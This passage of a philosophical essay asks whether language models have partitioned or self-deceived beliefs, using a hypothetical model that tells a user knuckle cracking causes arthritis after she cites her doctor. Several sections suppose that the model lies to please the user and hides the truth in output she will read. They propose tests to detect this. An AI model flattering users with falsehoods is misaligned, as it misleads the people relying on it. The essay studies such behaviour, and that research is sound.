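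Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first and simpler of the two experiments three times, but in some runs the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted in the essay's direction regardless of who wrote it. A person doesn't need to reconcile her opinions with an essay that someone else wrote, so dissonance doesn't explain the shift. However, their experiments did not vary choice, so they did not test the most interesting result. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the criticism, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance.

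Copying could also explain the effect of choice. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him more than someone who does it under orders. A model that had learned this should continue more favourably after a volunteer's essay, even if it had no desire to be consistent. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes a test that could help, in which subjects first have a chance to affirm an important personal value. In people, this greatly reduces or removes the change of attitude. If it had no effect on GPT-4o's ratings, the human explanation would look less likely.

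In the same work, simulated people built on a language model went through three classic dissonance experiments. Some made decisions using a built-in psychological theory of attitude change. The simplest kind had no such theory and showed no attitude change in any condition. So a model playing a person doesn't always show this human pattern, and GPT-4o's behaviour may depend on details of how Lehr and colleagues prompted it.

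### Did the model want the doctor to be right?

In the knuckle case, the belief that cracking causes arthritis would be wishful only if the model wanted it to be true, and nothing in the model's output suggests that it does. The model might want to please the user, but she hasn't said she hopes her doctor is right, and she might prefer to hear that her habit is harmless.

The case looks more like self-deception as Davidson describes it, because the probe suggests that the model represents the truth while asserting the opposite. But Katie sincerely believes that her wife is faithful, and the model may not believe what it tells the user. Davidson's account also requires the model to have acted with the intention of changing its own belief. If the model did believe the claim, it would meet two of Mele's conditions, because the claim is false and the evidence is against it. Researchers would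 then need to show that a desire had biased how the model weighed the evidence. If it had simply given too much weight to a doctor's opinion, its mistake would not be motivated.

Researchers could look for a wish of the model's own by asking it to persuade schoolchildren to stop cracking their knuckles, which would be easier if cracking caused arthritis. Before it wrote anything, they would give it a mixed set of studies and ask how likely the link was, explaining that a hospital would use the estimate to plan treatment. They would compare this with its estimate from the same studies when its task was to reassure worried patients. If the model gave a higher estimate in the first case and also used it when advising the hospital, that would be good evidence that its goal had affected what it took to be true.

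## Partitioned belief

The remaining verdict on the knuckle case is that the model's beliefs are partitioned. It may have both the true belief and the false one without connecting them. Philosophers have proposed that people's beliefs are divided in this way for two different reasons. Davidson divided the mind to explain how a motive can make someone irrational, as in akrasia and wishful thinking. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker divided a person's information to explain ordinary muddles, which need no motive. Their version is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require the model to want the falsehood to be true.

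### Dividing the mind to explain irrationality

Davidson thought that no interpreter could make sense of someone who believed an open contradiction. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* he therefore distinguishes accepting "*p* and not-*p*" from accepting *p*, accepting not-*p* and holding the two apart, which requires a mind with parts. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, sets out three ideas that Davidson took from Freud. First, the mind contains several semi-independent structures of thoughts, desires and memories. Second, each structure is like a person in that its contents can combine to cause further events, as they do in intentional action. Third, a state in one structure can affect another as a physical force would, without being a reason for the effect.

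Suppose a man insults Wayne although he judges it best not to. His desire to insult Wayne is a reason for the insult, but not for ignoring the principle that one should do what one judges best. On Davidson's account, the desire causes the man to ignore that principle without being a reason to do so, so Davidson places the two in different parts of the mind.

John Heil objected in 1989 that there is no need to divide the mind, because the man's desire may just be stronger than the importance he gives it when he decides what he has most reason to do. Amen replies that this describes akrasia without explaining how one mind can hold both the principle and an intention that contradicts it. He adds that Davidson's division is a conceptual device for interpreting people, not a theory of hidden mechanisms. This makes Davidson's view less extravagant than Heil thought, but it also means nobody could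 confirm it by finding the separate parts in a brain or in a model's activations.

Henden's *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* compares three philosophers' accounts of what makes a part of the mind separate. For Davidson, a desire and its supporting beliefs form a part when they cause something that they don't justify, and the part may disappear as soon as the person has acted. On Sebastian Gardner's account, parts last longer. Each forms around an enduring goal, such as pleasure or achievement, and its attitudes support one another and so gradually separate from the rest of the mind.

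David Pears treats the parts of a divided mind as more like agents. Suppose a woman wants another drink but believes that giving in would be irrational, a belief that would normally stop her. According to Pears, a sub-system that wants her to have the drink prevents the belief from stopping her. The sub-system can plan, and it may distract her from her reasons or invent new ones, much as one person manipulates another.

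Henden rejects all these divisions. If Davidson's parts exist by definition wherever a mental state has an irrational effect, mentioning them only redescribes the irrationality. If all attitudes belong to clusters like Gardner's, sensible actions come from clusters too, so the clusters don't explain why someone acts on the wrong desire. Pears's sub-system is supposed to exist because the woman's cautionary belief failed to stop her, but it is also supposed to have caused that failure, so it would have to act before it existed. Henden thinks more familiar mechanisms explain most cases. For instance, the woman may be thinking about how calming wine is, or caring too much about a pleasure because it is near.

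In the knuckle case, Pears's theory would require a sub-system that wanted to please the user and kept the truth from whatever produced the answer. Two answers are weak evidence for such a sub-system, because a trained tendency to agree would produce the same words.

### Dividing information to explain muddle

Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how someone who holds them might behave. On Nassau Street, he points across the street when asked which way is north. On the train, he points along the track. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railway are parallel.

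Lewis acted sensibly on one consistent picture of Princeton in some places and on another in others. As Egan points out, he didn't act like someone with a single, contradictory picture, who thought the town was geometrically impossible, and it is hard to imagine how such a person would act. Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's suggestion that it is more like an atlas, from which we select different maps at different times. Both of Lewis's maps showed the street and the railway as parallel, but their shared direction was different on each map.

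Information can also be available for one purpose and unavailable for another without any contradiction. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack. When asked how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. They compare him to a telephone book. Early computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which had the same listings as ordinary ones but were sorted by number. A hacker with only an ordinary book would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name that went with a number.

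Elga and Rayo represent a person's state of mind with an access table, which lists the information available to the person in different situations. They argue that a plain list of beliefs is not enough. One witness might confidently pick bearded men out of police line-ups but help a sketch artist draw a man with no beard. A second might pick out beardless men but describe a bearded one. "Believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't" applies equally to both witnesses, but an access table distinguishes them by showing that they would do opposite things in each situation.

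Access tables don't specify what goes on in the brain. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the bolder claim that people keep information in separate stores which they can consult independently. Contradictions within a store trigger a process that removes them, but those between stores need not. The same belief may be in several stores, and people normally revise one store at a time, so correcting the belief in one can leave copies in others. This makes a belief harder to change the more copies it has.

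Part of their evidence comes from a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, but the next message retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90 percent of those who had seen the correction still mentioned these materials when they answered questions about the fire. Asked "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?", for example, some replied "Burning paint". Yet more than 90 percent of those who received the immediate correction remembered it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original message and the correction. But the question about the fumes asked for a possible cause, so some participants may have guessed, giving the only explanation they had without believing it.

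They also cite research in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then unexpectedly had to estimate them again. The average of a person's two guesses was usually closer to the truth than either guess. If the errors in the two guesses have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has a variance of

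σ²(1 + ρ)/2,

which is smaller than σ² unless ρ is 1. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the errors were partly independent because each guess drew on a different store. However, someone who had one uncertain estimate, and picked a number near it at random each time, would show the same improvement. Language models make this alternative hard to ignore, because they usually do choose their words partly at random. Two different answers to the same prompt are therefore poor evidence of partition.

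### An access table for the knuckle case

If the model's beliefs about knuckles are partitioned, its access table might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| A user asks whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis | Cracking is harmless |
| A user asks for an encyclopedia entry on knuckles | Cracking is harmless |
| A user asks the question and adds that her doctor is sure it does | Cracking causes arthritis |
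| A user mentions her doctor's opinion and asks for advice about her hands | Cracking causes arthritis |

The table doesn't settle what the model believes without qualification. Elga and Rayo deny that having information available in one situation is enough for belief. They would attribute a belief only if the table predicted enough of what we expect from a believer, so this model might not count as simply believing either claim. Schwitzgebel says something similar about in-between cases, but the table also shows which claim guides the model in each situation.

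The table's predictions differ from what we should expect if the model were lying to please the user or had no settled belief about knuckles.

| Test | Partitioned belief | Lying to please | No settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make trivial changes to each question | Each question keeps its answer | Each question keeps its answer | Answers vary |
| The user says she hopes her doctor is wrong | Cracking causes arthritis | Cracking is harmless | No pattern |
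| After she mentions her doctor, ask for an estimate that she won't see | Relies on the falsehood | Relies on the truth | No pattern |
| Show the model both answers and the evidence | Settles on one answer and keeps it | May return to the falsehood when it would please her | Any agreement is unstable |

The hidden estimate is the most useful of these tests. A model that was only being agreeable to the user has no reason to mislead, say, a hospital asking how many patients will develop arthritis from cracking their knuckles. Researchers should ask for the estimate before the model answers the user, so that it can't copy that answer.

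None of these tests would refute someone like Shanahan, who argues that a simple chatbot has no beliefs because it can't check its claims against the world. He could accept that the model's answers fit the table perfectly and still say that the table describes only its output.

The probe's result makes partition harder to defend in this case. The probe classified the model's second answer as false, but a reliable probe should have classified it as true if the doctor's opinion had made the false belief available in place of the true one.

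A defender of partition can reply that two groups of beliefs may be active at once. Egan, adapting an example from Stalnaker, describes a chess player named Ron who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. One set of beliefs guides his moves and another guides his advice. Similarly, a true belief might affect the model's activations, and perhaps some of its other work, while a false one guides what it tells the user.

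A liar can also say one thing and rely on another, but she has to coordinate the two. If she knows that her advice is bad, she has a reason to keep her classmates from watching her play, whereas Ron has no such reason. If the model told the user that cracking causes arthritis and then, in the same conversation, wrote her an encyclopedia entry saying that it doesn't, partition would be more plausible. If it made the entry match its advice whenever she was going to read it, and wrote the truth otherwise, that would look like lying.

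### Facts that a model can recall in one direction

Some language models have had the same trouble as Jack. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and the models then failed to name the composer when given the title. They also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79 percent of the time, but only 33 percent when the question named the parent and asked for the child.

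Training had evidently stored the information in a form that made one question easier to answer than the other, just as a phone book makes it easier to find a number from a name than a name from a number. Models could work out the reverse when the statement was in the prompt. This fits the idea that they had trouble retrieving the fact, not understanding that if someone is a woman's son, she is his mother.

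GPT-4 is an older model, so its percentages don't show how far current models share the problem. A modern assistant can search the web for the answer, or use its reasoning trace to go through famous people one at a time and recall each one's mother. Either method would hide an asymmetry in the network without removing it, so researchers testing a new network for one should turn off its tools and make it answer immediately.

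The reversal curse is evidence of limited access, not of contradictory beliefs, but it could explain some of the falsehoods that models assert. A model that can correctly name a man's mother may be unable to retrieve his name when asked who her son is. If it answers anyway and gives a wrong name, it is guessing rather than lying. To check that it had the information, researchers could suggest the right name and see whether the model recognises it more reliably than wrong ones. Egan describes a woman who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Researchers would have to rule out that a model was merely agreeing.

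The model that researchers altered to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome shows a similar pattern, because only some of its answers reflected the change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory predicts this kind of failure, since correcting one store need not correct the others. But the alteration was artificial and may have changed the model in a way that ordinary learning doesn't.

### Recalling a fact and judging it true

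Research at Anthropic appears to support partition more directly. TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* reports that Anthropic's researchers found that a model used different internal mechanisms to respond to correct and incorrect statements. It handled "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red" as different kinds of problem instead of checking both against a single picture of the world. The finding can also be described as one mechanism recalling that bananas are yellow and another judging that the sentence "bananas are yellow" is true. These descriptions differ, and a news summary is weak evidence for the details of either.

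On either description, a model could recall a fact correctly and still accept a sentence that contradicts it, because different mechanisms would produce the two responses. But separate mechanisms can still produce consistent responses. A bank's website and its cash machines run on different software, but they show the same balance if both read it from the same account record. To establish partition, researchers would have to show that the mechanisms use different information and that this sometimes leads to conflicting responses.

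An experiment published by Anthropic suggests that recall and judgement can be connected. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. They found features in its activations that marked 1945 as a correct answer. Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, used these features to select that option. When the researchers weakened the features on 1945 and added them to a wrong year, the model's choice changed.

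The "correct answer" features seemed to depend partly on other features that represented 1945 as the year the war ended, so the model's judgement about which option was correct apparently drew on its recall of the date. Kamath and colleagues traced only a few prompts, and one would least expect recall and judgement to disagree on a well-known date. Tracing a fact on which the model's answers conflict would be more informative.

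Truth probes often fail to transfer from one kind of task to another, which is also compatible with partition but may instead be due to flaws in the probes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit a related difficulty about people. They see no important difference between two databases that are accessible only one at a time and one database that is only half accessible. They also say they have no idea what evidence could show whether a person failed to find information because it was badly organised or because the search was poor. Researchers have a better chance of finding out with a language model, since they can change the stored information and the retrieval process separately.

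### The weights, the conversation or the character

Lewis held both of his maps of Princeton, but what holds both beliefs about knuckles is less clear, because "the model" can refer to the network's weights, the system running in one conversation, or the assistant character that speaks in every conversation.

If each conversation has its own believer, as Chalmers suggests for quasi-beliefs, the knuckle case involves no partitioned belief. A single conversation could still contain partitioned beliefs if the model, like Ron, acted on one belief while sincerely expressing another.

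The weights are a more natural place to look for an atlas. Elga and Rayo ask what fact about Jack, before anyone asks him anything, explains why he will so quickly come up with Beatrice Ogden's apartment number. Someone who says that Jack has no belief until he hears the question still has to explain this, presumably by appealing to his memory. Between conversations, the weights play the same role as Jack's memory, explaining why the neutral question will get one answer and the question about the doctor another. On this picture, the weights contain the whole atlas, and each conversation uses one map from it.

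A system with several maps of the world isn't necessarily a believer. Egan asks how fragmented a single subject can be before we should say that there are several subjects, or none. He imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night. One reason to treat Lewis as one person with two maps is that he could notice the conflict between them and correct his beliefs for good. When a model detects a conflict in one conversation, its weights stay the same, so the next user may get the old answers. Developers who notice the conflict can retrain the weights, but the model may not have detected it itself. Notes that carry over between conversations would make a model more like Lewis in this respect.

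The assistant character is harder to define. It has a name and a fairly constant manner, and users think of it as the thing they talk to. If the character is the believer, both answers about knuckles count as its own, as they would if the weights were the believer. But the claims it makes when a user asks it to play a flat-earther don't count as its own, although the same weights produce them. Attributing beliefs to the character rather than the weights therefore lets us exclude fiction. A fictionalist would deny that the character really believes anything.

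Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by looking for contradictions within a single conversation in which the model keeps the same character. On all three views, such a contradiction would belong to one believer. This is a demanding test because the model can read everything it has already written in the conversation, so a lack of access to its earlier answer can't explain the contradiction.

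Keeping beliefs apart isn't always a fault. Egan argues that someone whose ways of forming beliefs are unreliable may do better to isolate the results, so that they don't corrupt everything else she thinks. Separate conversations provide this isolation for a language model. If a user persuades it that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the mistake affects only that user's conversation. However, the same separation also keeps good corrections from spreading.

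### How many parts are too many?

With enough partitions, we could explain anything a model says. If it told one user on Tuesday that cracking knuckles is harmless and another on Wednesday that it causes arthritis, we could give it a Tuesday belief and a Wednesday belief. Elga and Rayo recognise that a table with too many narrow situations lists what someone does without explaining it. They look for enough situations to account for the person's behaviour but few enough to reveal a pattern. Egan considers it an urgent open question how to limit the number of parts.

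One way to enforce a limit is to require the table to predict new answers. Suppose a model has answered 40 differently worded questions about knuckle cracking, saying "harmless" to half and "arthritis" to the rest. A table with 40 rows, one for each question, fits these answers perfectly but predicts nothing about the next question. A table with two rows, one for questions that report a doctor's opinion and one for questions that don't, predicts the answer to every new question. If the model's answers were as random as coin tosses, this table would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of correctly predicting all of the next 20.

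Such a success would show that the model's answers have stable triggers, but a model that lies whenever a user mentions a doctor would have them too. The answers that follow each trigger should also be consistent with one another. After the user mentions her doctor, a model with a partitioned belief should advise her to stop cracking her knuckles, predict more arthritis among people who crack theirs, and treat a study finding no link as evidence against its claim. If it repeats the sentence about arthritis but draws none of these conclusions, there is little reason to call that part of the table a belief. A model that is deliberately lying could draw the same conclusions to maintain the lie, so researchers should also look for them in work that the user won't see.

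Finding the divisions inside the model would also help. Bendaña and Mandelbaum tie the parts of a mind to real differences in how it stores information, so they can't simply posit a new part for each surprising answer. In a model, researchers could try to alter the information behind the answers about doctors and check whether the neutral answers stayed the same. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who finds fragmentation models promising, warns that talk of information stored in different fragments is still "a crude simplification". A model might have no separate stores and still retrieve different information in response to different prompts.

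Finally, the contradiction should disappear when the parts are brought together. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that make their states of mind more unified. Researchers could prompt a model to do this by showing it both of its answers about knuckles, along with the studies, and asking which is right. In the same conversation, they should then ask new questions, some in which the user mentions a doctor and some in which the user doesn't. If the model's beliefs had merely been separate, it should now answer both kinds of question consistently.

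This result would need a comparison, because limited access can have other causes. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an approach based on how a thinker processes representations. A model might have a single body of information about knuckles but need several steps of reasoning to apply it when a doctor's opinion conflicts with it. In that case, more room to reason might correct the answer, even if the model never saw what it had said before. Researchers could give some copies extra room to reason and show others the conflicting answer. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since a model that reasons for longer may come across the other belief by itself. But if the model could see both answers and all the evidence, and still gave each user the answer her question had triggered before, a lack of contact between its beliefs could not explain the contradiction.
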